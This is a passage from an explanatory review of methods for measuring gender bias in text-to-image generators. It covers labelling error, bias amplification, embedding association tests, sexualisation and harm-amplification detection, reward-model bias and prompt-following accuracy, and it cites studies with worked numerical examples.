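These errors matter most when researchers measure small differences. Teo and colleagues cite earlier papers that reported fairness improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%. The smallest relative error in their own StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin tests was 4.98%, so those improvements could be artefacts of the classifier.

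Labelling errors change some bias scores more than others, depending on the statistic used. In a sensitivity test in *TIBET*, the labelling model was wrong 18% of the time, which changed the MAD-based score by about 13% and a score based on the standard deviation by about 29%.

The correction needs both error rates, and many audits don't measure them. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images but report only overall agreement, which doesn't show whether the classifier was more likely to miss women or men. The correction also works only if the error rates are the same for every prompt. That is doubtful if the classifier relies on clothing, as the one Girrbach and colleagues checked sometimes did. Such a classifier might recognise a woman in a nurse's uniform more reliably than a woman in a hard hat. An auditor who suspects this should hand-label a sample for each occupation.

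### Does the generator exaggerate its training data?

A third possible reference is the data the model learned from. If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of the generated engineers are, the model seems to have made the skew worse. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measure it for each occupation as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the training data. They leave out occupations where the skew changes direction between the two.

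"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 images per prompt. It compared the gender ratios in these images with those in training images, which it first selected by searching captions for the name of the occupation. On this comparison, the model amplified the bias in its training images by 12.57 percentage points on average.

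The captions were quite different from the prompts. More than half of the captions specified a gender, and people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions included the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A search for every caption containing "mechanic" therefore returns many pictures captioned "female mechanic", whereas the test prompt doesn't specify a gender. Some occupation words also had different meanings in the captions and the generated images. "President" in a caption could mean the president of a company or a sports team, while the model usually drew something like a US president.

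The apparent amplification shrank as the comparison became fairer:

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions with no gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure somewhat understates the model's amplification, because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions with no gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, a more informative result.

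So about two thirds of the original 12.57 points came from comparing dissimilar texts. Some amplification may remain, since the final average is 4.35 points and the difference from zero is unlikely to be due to chance for two of the four prompts. Together with the correlation that Girrbach and colleagues found, these results suggest that early versions of Stable Diffusion mostly reproduce the associations in their training data.

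The comparison with training data doesn't make the output any less skewed. In the engineer example, women are 10% of the training images whose captions don't mention gender and 10% of the generated images, so a viewer still sees one woman in ten. The comparison is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix, because it suggests that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts could help.

### One generator, several answers

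Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, studied gender bias outside occupations. They preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and methods in advance, and generated 1,344 images in March and April 2025. For 576 of the images, they asked for a colour portrait photograph of "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person" and coded the gender by hand. Each percentage below comes from 64 images.

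| Share of women | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| "warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% |
| "competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% |

Women were 73% of the total for "person", although the researchers had predicted that men would outnumber them. Adding "warm" made no detectable difference, although they had predicted it would increase the share of women. Adding "competent" did increase the share of men, as they had predicted, and multiplied the odds of getting a man by nine.

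A pooled count would have hidden this. Across the three prompts, 56% of the people Stable Diffusion drew were women, which looks close to balanced, even though none of the people it drew as competent were women.

The results for "person" are hard to reconcile with the results for occupations. Gupta and Brown found that 81% of the people Stable Diffusion XL drew across 20 jobs were men. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their models to show more women, or that the phrase "color portrait" is itself associated with women. Their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

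DALL-E 3 varies similarly. Its average deviation was about 2 points for "person" and 38.5 for hospital executives. In *BAFIS* it was 19.5 points, the lowest of the generators tested. The studies accessed the model through different products, which may account for some of the variation. Still, giving a generator a single gender bias score without naming the prompts used seems misleading.

Weinmann and colleagues also looked at how the generators depict each gender. They asked for "a man" 384 times and "a woman" 384 times, so the counts would be equal by design. On average, the women tilted their heads 7.7 degrees and the men 5.6, and the women's faces took up less of the picture. Both results varied by platform, with no clear difference in head tilt for Midjourney or in face size for Stable Diffusion.

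They had planned to record only whether each person smiled, but everyone smiled in the DALL-E images and almost nobody did in Midjourney's. They measured the curve of the lips instead, and found that women smiled more strongly than men in the DALL-E and Stable Diffusion images. Because they changed the measure after seeing the images, this finding is somewhat weaker evidence than the rest.

Published audits lag behind the products. *BAFIS* came out in June 2026 and reports on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1. Balestri's test from January 2026 covers more recent systems, but OpenAI has since released newer image models. The two systems Balestri tested had opposite gender defaults, so it isn't safe to assume that a newer one will skew in a particular direction.

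### What a count can show about under-representation

Under-representation means that a group appears less often than a stated reference, so a count is direct evidence of it. How far the claim depends on the reference varies by occupation. Three examples from Gupta and Brown's four Stable Diffusion models illustrate this:

| Occupation | Women in the images | Women in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
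| Programmer | 0–3% | 22% |
| Firefighter | 0–6% | 8% |
| Nurse | 58–65% | 87% |

Women are clearly under-represented among the programmers compared with either an even split or the actual workforce. The firefighter images are far from an even split but fairly close to the workforce, and with 100 images per model, some of the remaining gap could be chance. Among the nurses, women are over-represented compared with an even split but under-represented compared with the workforce.

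The programmer result is also robust to labelling error. If women really made up 22% of the programmers in the images, matching the workforce, a classifier that labelled only 3% as women would have to be mistaking at least 86 of every 100 women for men. No classifier in these studies has an error rate close to that, although a separate check on images of programmers would be needed to confirm the result.

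Even when a group never appears, a count can also limit how common it is likely to be in a model's output. Stable Diffusion XL produced no women in 64 images of a "competent person". It might still produce some, but if women made up more than about 5% of its output for that prompt, 64 images without one would be unlikely.

All of these figures come from prompts that researchers wrote. Gupta and Brown note that many people who use Stable Diffusion change the default settings or add a list of things to avoid, either of which can change who appears. Users also discard images they don't like. To find out how often women appear on a hospital's website, an auditor would need the prompts its staff typed and the pictures they chose to publish, and none of these studies collected either.

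## Stereotypes in roles, objects and settings

An even gender split can hide stereotypes, whether it is measured across jobs or within a single activity. Suppose an auditor generates 100 pictures of people doing housework and gets 50 women and 50 men. If every woman is washing dishes and every man is mowing a lawn, the pictures are stereotyped even though the count is balanced. This can happen even with a single prompt, such as "A person in an office", which could produce women and men equally often but show the men giving presentations and the women taking notes.

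To detect this, a metric has to measure whether gender is associated with something else in the picture. Researchers either specify the activity and see which gender the model draws, or vary the specified gender and see what else changes.

### Housework, money and machinery

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts: 1,405 everyday activities reported by US crowd workers, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt had five phrasings that referred to the person differently, such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague". Five open models (two versions of Flux and three recent versions of Stable Diffusion) each generated 40 images per phrasing, for a total of about 3.2 million. The researchers discarded images with no recognisable man or woman and images that showed both,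 which left 2,293,295.

They grouped similar prompts and calculated women's share of the images for each group, averaged over the five models:

| Area | Women's share of the images |
|---|---|
| Care | Nursing jobs 96%, baby care 88% |
| Household | Laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making beds 65%, mowing the lawn 15%, other outside work 5% |
| Work and money | Teaching 63%, job interviews 41%, regular work 34%, money-making 24% |
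| Technical and physical work | Car maintenance 8%, construction jobs 1%, installation jobs about 0% |

The pattern for care and technical work is very clear for this kind of result. The finance result is weaker than it sounds because the "money-making" group includes prompts like "worrying about money and time", which aren't about financial work.

These shares also combine the models' gender associations with their general tendency to draw men. Women made up only 27% of the people drawn with musical instruments, so instruments as a group look masculine. But flutes and violins had the highest shares of women, while drums, saxophones and guitars leaned towards men, which matches common stereotypes about who plays what. An auditor who looks only at the distance from 50% would miss this pattern. It seems better to also compare each prompt with the model's usual share of women. Because that share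 is below 50%, laundry at 68% is stronger evidence of a stereotype than its distance from 50% suggests, and regular work at 34% is weaker evidence.

Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with the US workforce for 365 of the occupations. Depending on the model, the images exaggerated the male majority in 79–88% of mostly male occupations, but exaggerated the female majority in only 41–63% of mostly female ones. Stereotypes alone would exaggerate both majorities, so the models' tendency to draw men probably explains much of the difference.

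No such statistics exist for most everyday activities. For chores, the researchers relied on a rather old study of household labour, Scott Coltrane's from 1989. It lists making beds and vacuuming as shared chores, but some models drew mostly women doing them. Computer gaming is a better example of a stereotype. Women were 9% of the gamers in the images, but the idea that gamers are typically male is more stereotype than reality, according to research cited by Girrbach and colleagues.

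Labelling errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps. The classifier agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test photographs, and the researchers cropped each person out of the picture so it couldn't rely on the background. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. One group of activities was only 2% female because its prompts mentioned a son, so not every "gender-neutral" prompt was neutral.

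The activities an auditor chooses also affect the results. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a search for prompts that push the output towards one gender. For prompts that place a person in some context, the search for male-leaning prompts ended with output showing 80% men and 10% women, while the search for female-leaning ones ended with 31% men and 69% women.

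### An association test for images

Counting doesn't work well for pictures with several people, or with nobody whose gender is clear. In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead proposed an embedding similarity test adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test. In the original test, people sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. Those who sort faster when "career" shares a key with "male" are said to associate the two.

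The image version for careers and family works as follows:

1. Write neutral prompts about each concept, using the template "a person focusing on" followed by a career or family word.
2. Make masculine and feminine copies by replacing "person" with words like "man" or "girl".
3. Generate ten images from every prompt.
4. Turn each image into an embedding with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions.
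5. Check whether the neutral images lie closer to the masculine or the feminine ones, and whether this differs between career and family.

For one neutral image $x$, the association with men is

$$\text{Asc}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{a}\cos(x,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b}\cos(x,b)$$

where $a$ runs over the masculine images for the same concept and $b$ over the feminine ones. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The differential association is the gap between the two concepts:

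$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\text{Asc}(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y}\text{Asc}(y)$$

Here $x$ runs over the neutral career images and $y$ over the neutral family images. Dividing $S$ by the pooled standard deviation of the individual scores gives the effect size $d$. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 or more is large.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a neutral career image has an average similarity of 0.71 to the masculine images and 0.65 to the feminine ones. Its association score is 0.06. With four images per concept, each from a different prompt, the scores might be:

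| Concept | Association scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Family | 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03 | 0.00 |

The differential association is 0.03. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.026, so $d$ is about 1.2, which counts as large.

The permutation test then measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, by shuffling the labels "career" and "family" and recalculating $S$ each time. There are 70 ways to split eight scores into two groups of four, and 14 of them give a gap of at least 0.03 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.20, so this "large" effect could easily be due to chance. With many more images there are too many splits to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random.

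In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they found that career was more masculine than family ($S$ = 0.026, $d$ = 0.64, $p$ < 0.001). For science and arts, they found a smaller difference ($d$ = 0.19, $p$ = 0.20) and concluded that the model lacks the bias people show.

That second result doesn't rule out bias. Wang and colleagues also asked three students to judge 20 neutral images for each concept. The students linked 75% of the science images to men but 30% of the arts images, a gap of 45 points. The gap was 35 points for career and family, where the test did detect a bias. The samples are small, but they suggest that the test can miss an association that people notice.

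Because of its design, the test can also miss severe under-representation. If a generator drew only men for both career and family, both sets of neutral images would lie close to the masculine ones, and the difference between them would be near zero, giving a low score. An auditor therefore also needs a count of the men and women depicted.

### Bias in the encoder

An embedding score depends partly on the associations of the model that produces the embeddings. If CLIP has learned to link briefcases with men, a neutral picture of a woman with a briefcase would lie closer to the masculine images than it should, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the bias to the generator. The association test partly protects against this because the masculine and feminine images both concern careers, so anything they share cancels out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may still add bias.

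The encoder used to score generated images may have gender associations of its own. In their work on LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which other researchers removed the gender words from captions and used CLIP to search for matching photographs. About 64% of the results showed men, although that figure also depends on how many men were in the photo collection. Switching to an encoder trained only on images wouldn't necessarily help, since similar tests have found human-like gender associations in those models too. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links the associations in CLIP-type models to their training data. Two auditors using different encoders could therefore score the same pictures differently.

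Some scores include the encoder's associations directly. In *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) build on a score that adds up four associations. One of these compares texts only with other texts, so it reflects CLIP's bias whatever images the generator produces. When they extended the score to non-binary people, the embeddings for non-binary terms and images leaned towards the female ones, so they had to add an offset to the formula to compensate.

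Even with a perfect encoder, these scores would not measure harm. The largest effect that Wang and colleagues report is 1.49, more than twice the effect for career and family. It comes from a test of whether flowers are associated with pleasantness more strongly than insects are, which they included because the association harms nobody. Similarly, *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that CLIP links beards with men much more than with women, which is accurate.

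### Changing one word

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested how gender words in a prompt affect the rest of the image. They took about 73,000 gender-neutral captions and profession prompts and wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each, for example by replacing "person" with "man" or "woman". Three early Stable Diffusion models then generated images from the neutral, masculine and feminine prompts using the same starting noise, so that only the gender wording differed.

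The surroundings changed along with the person. In one example, "a person playing an instrument", the instrument changed, and in others the layout of the scene changed. Some of these changes may have little to do with gender, because changing almost any word alters the picture somewhat. Replacing "person" with "adult" would show how much change to expect from an edit that leaves gender unspecified.

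Neutral prompts consistently gave images closer to the masculine ones. For one caption collection and Stable Diffusion 2.0, the average similarities were:

| Measure | Neutral and feminine | Neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.817 |
| DINO, an encoder trained without captions | 0.545 | 0.581 |
| Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of pixels | 0.543 | 0.571 |

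Measures that don't involve CLIP show the same direction, so CLIP's own associations can't fully explain the result. It is less clear how much the result adds to a simple count of men and women in the images. If a model draws a man for most neutral prompts, those images will naturally resemble its images of men. Showing that the settings are masculine too would require a separate analysis of the images from neutral prompts that show women.

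Wu and colleagues also found the gap in the text embeddings, before any image is generated, and concluded that the bias originates there. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the difference is tiny in version 2.0, where the text similarities are 0.982 and 0.980. An experiment that changed only the text encoder would be more convincing.

Their results on objects are easier to interpret. They used software to name the objects in each image and gave every object a score, which is the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts. A score of 0.5 means no skew. These scores are for prompts from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, again with version 2.0:

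| Object | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball team | 0.91 | About 10 times as common with masculine prompts |
| Child | 0.31 | About 2 times as common with feminine prompts |
| Meal | 0.25 | 3 times as common with feminine prompts |
| Family | 0.11 | About 8 times as common with feminine prompts |
| Bikini | 0.01 | Almost only with feminine prompts |

The object labels and scores need some caution. "Cocktail dress" scored 1 in another set of prompts, which would mean that only the men in the images wore them. The software more likely mislabelled men's formal clothes. The researchers checked 100 images by hand, but only for nouns that appeared in the prompts, and "cocktail dress" wasn't necessarily one of them. Some scores also come from very few images. "Dirt field" scored 0.17 in a set where an object needed only five appearances to be included, and one masculine and five feminine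 images would give that score.

The gender differences were mostly in things the prompt didn't mention. If a prompt named a guitar, a guitar was about as likely to appear with a man as with a woman, whereas clothes and backgrounds varied with gender. The extended version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), reports an exception for COCO, the largest of the five prompt sets, where named objects also differed by gender. The smaller sets may have had too few named objects to reveal a slight difference. Even so, the advice that users describe more of the scene seems sound, because it leaves less for the model to fill in from gender.

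### Smiles and lowered heads

Image generators can portray women and men differently even when they have the same job and surroundings. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun et al., 2023) examined 15,300 images of 153 occupations from DALL-E 2, a model OpenAI has since replaced. More women than men were smiling and had their heads pitched downward, especially in occupations where women predominate. Both this difference and the imbalance in the number of women and men shown were greater than in Google Images, which suggests that the model exaggerated biases in the pictures people already see.

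Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, found a similar gap in two later generators, using 602 images of workers made in 2024. In DALL-E 3's images, 67% of the women and 28% of the men smiled. In Ideogram's, the figures were about 75% and 33%. Nearly half of DALL-E 3's men looked focused on their work, compared with 23% of its women. DALL-E 3 drew only 39 women, so its percentages for women are rough, but the gap in smiling is too large to be due to chance.

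Occupation could explain part of why women smile more in generated images. If a generator draws women mainly in jobs that involve serving customers, and people in those jobs smile for photographs, women will smile more overall. But occupation can't explain the whole difference, because the prompts Weinmann and colleagues used for their portraits included no job, and women still smiled more intensely in images from the two generators that drew smiles.

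Weinmann and colleagues also suggest such details matter because earlier research found that people judge unsmiling faces as more dominant, and that someone can seem more competent when their face fills more of the picture. But women smile more than men in a century of American yearbook photographs, so a generator could produce the gap in smiling by copying how people pose.

### When a difference is a stereotype

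Wu and colleagues state that their method finds differences whether or not anyone would object to them. In their example, linking women with dresses may be fine, but linking them with kitchens may not be. An auditor who wants to call the link with kitchens a stereotype needs evidence beyond the score.

If women in the relevant country spend somewhat more time in kitchens than men in real life, a generator that shows women in kitchens slightly more often than men could be accurate, while a skew several times larger would be an over-generalisation. Even an accurate skew can present a role as natural for women, but exaggeration makes the case for stereotyping much stronger.

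The auditor should also hold the role constant. Prompts for "a woman working as a chef" and "a man working as a chef" ought to produce similar kitchens. If the man appears in a restaurant kitchen and the woman in a home kitchen, differences in who does which job can't explain the contrast. People should check the objects in a sample of these images, and any embedding score should be similar across more than one encoder.

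Someone then has to judge what the association means, because the same object can be trivial in one culture and demeaning in another. Wu and colleagues recommend assessing each case in its cultural context. One reasonable method is to show the images to women and men from the intended audience, without mentioning the hypothesis, and ask what each picture suggests about the person's abilities and social role. If they describe the woman as a cook at home and the man as a professional, that is direct evidence of a stereotype in the pictures. Testing whether the pictures change what viewers believe about women in general requires a different experiment.

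## Sexualised depictions and unequal prompt following

An image generator could depict women and men equally often, in the same jobs and settings, and still show the women in less clothing. It could also follow requests for men more reliably than requests for women. Sexualised images of women can cause dignitary harm by degrading them, and unreliable results for requests that mention women may be a quality-of-service harm. Counting women and men doesn't detect either problem, so researchers run a further test, usually a detector for sexual content or a check of the images against the prompt.

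### Comparing flag rates for women and men

The basic test runs every image through a detector for sexual content, known as an NSFW ("not safe for work") detector, and compares the share of women and men that it flags. The catalogue by Luna and colleagues includes two studies from 2023 that do this. Garcia and co-authors counted the images flagged by a safety filter made for Stable Diffusion. Ghosh and Caliskan used a detector that gives each image a probability of being "sexy" and a probability of being "neutral", which preserves more information than a yes or no.

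Ghosh and Caliskan's prompts covered 27 countries as well as gender. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) summarises the earlier study's finding that Stable Diffusion heavily sexualised women of colour, particularly Latin American women. An average for all women would therefore understate the problem for some and overstate it for others.

The comparison depends on the detector making similar mistakes for women and men. Suppose 2% of a generator's images are sexual for each gender, and the detector catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless images of women but only 1% of the harmless images of men, perhaps because it reacts to bare shoulders. The flag rates are then

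$$\text{women: } 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%$$

$$\text{men: } 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 2.8\%$$

The auditor would report that the generator sexualises women more than twice as often as men, when there is no difference. Almost three quarters of the flagged images of women would be false alarms. Sexual images are rare in this example, so even a modest false-alarm rate has a large effect on the number flagged.

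To guard against this, an auditor can hand-label a random sample of flagged and unflagged images for each gender and correct the rates, as with errors in gender labels. But the labellers may share the detector's double standard, so they need a written rule for cases such as bare chests. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) reports that in AI images of athletes and other people, women more often wore revealing clothing such as bathing suits, while men were more often shirtless and hyper-muscular. In such images, a tool that measured bare skin might rate the men as more exposed, while a detector that treats male chests as harmless might flag only the women.

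The Toronto researchers also found that objectification was common, because the clothes emphasised appearance over function. Objectifying someone means treating them as a body or a set of body parts and disregarding human characteristics such as emotions. This overlaps only partly with nudity. An NSFW detector would probably miss a picture of a clothed woman cropped to show only her legs, which could be objectifying, and flag a nude in an anatomy textbook, which usually isn't.

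Luna and colleagues' definition of dignitary harm draws on studies of objectification, including Asim's *Through the AI looking glass* (2026), which measures gendered objectification in images that users generated. These images are closer to real use than images generated from an auditor's prompts. But without the users' prompts, it is hard to tell whether the model or the user introduced the sexual content.

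Human raters don't always judge images of women to be more sexualised than images of men. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated how NSFW images were. The prompts varied by gender and used positive, neutral or negative wording. Images of women from neutral prompts received significantly lower ratings, while negative wording led to higher ratings for both genders. This is evidence against the idea that generators sexualise women whatever the prompt. A single flag rate per gender could hide this pattern, so it seems better to report a rate for each type of prompt.

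### Differences among girls

Comparing women with men can also miss differences within a gender. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than White girls of the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether four image generators reproduce it. They generated 360 images with each model, asking for Black and White girls aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress. Automatic scoring didn't describe the images faithfully, so 192 people estimated the girls' ages and rated how revealing the outfits were from 1 to 5, with six ratings per image.

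| Generator | Clothing rating, Black girls minus White girls |
|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | +0.51 to +0.77, depending on age |
| Meta's generator | +0.20 to +0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +0.04 to +0.12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.16 to +0.17 |

The result for Playground is strong. Meta's differences are small, and only one of the three is statistically significant at the 5% level. The other two generators show no clear difference in clothing. Raters also judged the Black 18-year-olds to be 2.2 years older than the White ones in Meta's images and 3.5 years older in Playground's.

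One of the three adjectives in the prompts was sexual, so the study doesn't measure only unrequested sexualisation. The comparison between the two races is still fair because the prompts used the same adjectives for both.

In this study, the two generators with no clear racial difference dressed the 14- and 18-year-olds of both races in more revealing clothes than the other two did. A gap of zero can mean that a generator treats two groups equally badly, so an audit should report the rating for each group as well as the difference.

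### Pictures more harmful than the prompt

If a user asks for a sexual picture of an adult and gets one, the generator has only done as asked. The complaint is stronger when the prompt was harmless. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, define harm amplification as occurring when

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

where $H(i)$ is the harm level of the image on its own, $H(t)$ is the harm level of the prompt and $\tau$ is a threshold. They leave the threshold open because the right value depends on the product and its users. One of their examples is the prompt "black gay man", for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a shirtless man. Changing the word for race made little difference, but changing the word for sexual orientation made the result much less sexual.

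They propose three ways to detect harm amplification:

- Score the prompt and the image with separate classifiers. Flag an image if its score is above roughly the 95th percentile for prompts with a similar score.
- Sort both scores into the same five levels, and flag an image if its level is higher than the prompt's.
- Use CLIP embeddings to measure how close the prompt and the image each are to words such as "nude". Flag an image if it is closer than the prompt by more than the threshold.

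To test these methods, Hao and colleagues had five or six trained raters label the prompts and images separately in 1,125 pairs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the raters also counted as amplified, and recall is the share of the raters' cases that the method caught. The results for sexual content were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile threshold | 0.86 | 0.99 |
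| Five levels | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.59 | 0.92 |

About four in ten of the CLIP flags were wrong, so they are a poor basis for comparing genders unless someone checks the flagged images. The percentile method takes its thresholds from a generator's own output, in this case Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for about 497,000 prompts, so it finds images that are unusually sexual for that generator. If a generator routinely sexualised harmless prompts, the thresholds would be higher and the method could miss those images.

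Hao and colleagues found that pictures of women were significantly more likely than pictures of men to be more sexual than their prompts. They used the raters' labels for this comparison, so errors by an NSFW detector can't explain the result. They found no significant gender difference for violence, which suggests that the raters weren't stricter about pictures of women in general.

The study can't show how common this is in ordinary use, because the prompt-image pairs came from a public challenge to find prompts that make generators fail. A single rater can also decide a pair's label, because a pair counts as amplified if a larger share of raters flagged the image than flagged the prompt.

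Part of the cause may be how developers try to improve their generators. A reward model is a program that scores generated images, often after training on people's choices between pictures. Developers use the scores to tune a generator or to pick the best of several images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how raising the score changes an image. They kept the prompt fixed, for example "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score, and compared the first image with the last.

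The effect was largest with PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app. On average, the share of images classified as NSFW rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of the visible person that was bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

This before-and-after design is better than a simple comparison of flag rates. If the detector flags a fixed extra share of women, that share appears in both the first and last images and cancels out. The bias wouldn't cancel out if the detector were also more sensitive to small changes in women's clothing. But the measure of bare skin doesn't depend on the detector, and its result is in the same direction.

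Together, the two measures are good evidence that PickScore rewards sexualised pictures of women. They don't show how much this bias has affected any commercial product, because Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted only the starting noise and left other methods, such as retraining the generator, to future work.

Unrequested sexualisation can also affect real people. In *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs*, a Digital Camera World writer describes uploading 30 photos of herself to an AI photo service. She was fully clothed in all of them, and most showed only her face. She then asked for pictures of herself in a blue yoga outfit in front of the Taj Mahal, and one of the results showed her topless. One account can't establish how often this happens, but the person harmed is much easier to identify when the picture shows a real woman than when the woman doesn't exist.

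### Abuse that a user asks for

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, to remove clothing from photographs of women. Fisher (2026) writes in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* that many women suffered severe distress after Grok generated images of them in bikinis, in sexual positions or covered in blood and bruises. People also reportedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

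This is a different problem from a generator that sexualises women by default. The user requests the harmful content, so the image may be no more harmful than the prompt, and a harm amplification score could be zero. A test of prompt following would count the image as a success, and an audit based on neutral prompts would miss the problem too. Evaluators should test whether the product refuses such requests, and ask the people in the photographs about the harm.

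Gender matters here because so many of the targets are women, but parity is the wrong goal. If a product generated undressed images of men as readily as it does of women, the gap would shrink but there would be more victims.

When users modify a model, it is harder to distinguish what the model does by default from what the user requested. Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, studied more than 40 million images and over 230,000 models from CivitAI, a platform for sharing open image generators. Many users adapt models with small add-ons, which can specialise them for particular tasks. Wagner and Cetinić argue that these methods also make it easier to produce non-consensual deepfakes and hypersexualised content. For example, someone could install an add-on made for sexual images and then type an innocent prompt for a picture of a woman. Anyone who saw only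 the prompt and the image might conclude that the model had sexualised her unasked, even though the user had effectively asked for it by choosing the add-on.

People sometimes disagree about whether software or a person sexualised an image. The Australian broadcaster Nine News published an altered photograph of the politician Georgie Purcell that turned her dress into a crop top and skirt and made her breasts look larger. According to Capsule, Nine blamed "automation by Photoshop", while Photoshop's maker, Adobe, said the edit would have needed human approval. Both could be partly right, since the software might have suggested the change and an editor might have accepted it without looking closely. Nine published the picture in either case, but an investigator would need the editing history to tell how much of the fault lies with the software.

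### Does the generator draw the person requested?

When a prompt states a gender, an auditor can mark the result as right or wrong. Gender accuracy is the share of images that show the requested gender:

$$\text{accuracy}_g = \frac{\text{images for gender } g \text{ that show gender } g}{\text{all images requested for gender } g}$$

The gap in quality of service is the difference in how accurately a generator follows prompts for men and for women when the prompts are otherwise identical. Every image should match its prompt, so there is no need to debate the reference distribution, as there is when counting the men and women generated from gender-neutral prompts.

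The result still depends on the classifier that labels the images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that they misclassified women substantially more often than men, especially when the prompt gave the woman a negative trait. Such errors can make a generator that follows prompts equally well for both genders appear worse for women. For example, if a generator draws the requested gender 98% of the time for both, but the classifier correctly recognises 98% of the men and only 90% of the women, the measured accuracy would be about 96% for men and 88% for women.

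Gender accuracy also doesn't measure whether the image matches the rest of the prompt. Luna and colleagues give the example of "a female teacher, no smile", for which a generator might draw a smiling woman. That image would count as accurate even though it isn't what the user asked for. Some researchers therefore measure how well the whole image matches the prompt, often by comparing CLIP embeddings of the two. Others have a model write a caption for the image and compare that with the prompt.

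As with the association test, the scoring model's own gender bias can distort these results. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied CLIP and several other scorers, and found that the scores for pictures of workers correlated with the share of women in the occupation. Pictures showing the usual gender for a job tended to score higher. A picture of a female mechanic could therefore score lower than an equally good picture of a male one, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the generator follows prompts for women less well.

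A developer who tunes a generator to raise such scores, hoping to improve prompt following, might also get more images of men. In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues started with images of particular demographic groups, paired them with prompts that didn't state gender or race, and adjusted the noise to raise the score. With CLIP, more than 26% of the images first labelled as women ended up labelled as men. With ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences, the figure was more than 39%. These changes didn't contradict the prompts, which allowed either gender.

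Breaking the prompt into separate questions for people to answer seems safer. For the teacher, raters would say whether the picture shows a woman, whether she looks like a teacher and whether she is smiling. This is slower, but it shows which part of the prompt the generator failed to follow, and raters are less likely to mark down a picture of a female mechanic for being unusual.

Gender counts can also miss stereotypes in scenes with two people. If every image shows a male CEO and a female assistant, the count is balanced even though the roles are stereotyped. Wan and Chang's Paired Stereotype Test, which Wan and colleagues describe in their survey, uses prompts for two people in one image and measures how often their genders match the stereotypes for their roles. Wan and Chang concluded that image generators magnify occupational gender bias. They also found that BLIP-2, a model that answers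 questions about pictures, couldn't reliably identify gender in complicated images such as those with several people, so the test needs human annotators.

The same idea would work for prompts that state both genders. If a user asks for "a woman CEO and her male assistant", the picture could include one woman and one man but show the man as the CEO and the woman as the assistant. An auditor should therefore score whether each gender has the requested role, because checking only that both genders appear would miss this mistake.

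### Diversity at the cost of accuracy

A developer can make the output more balanced by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to show people of different genders. This works well for a prompt like "a surgeon", where any gender would be accurate, but badly when the facts determine who should appear.

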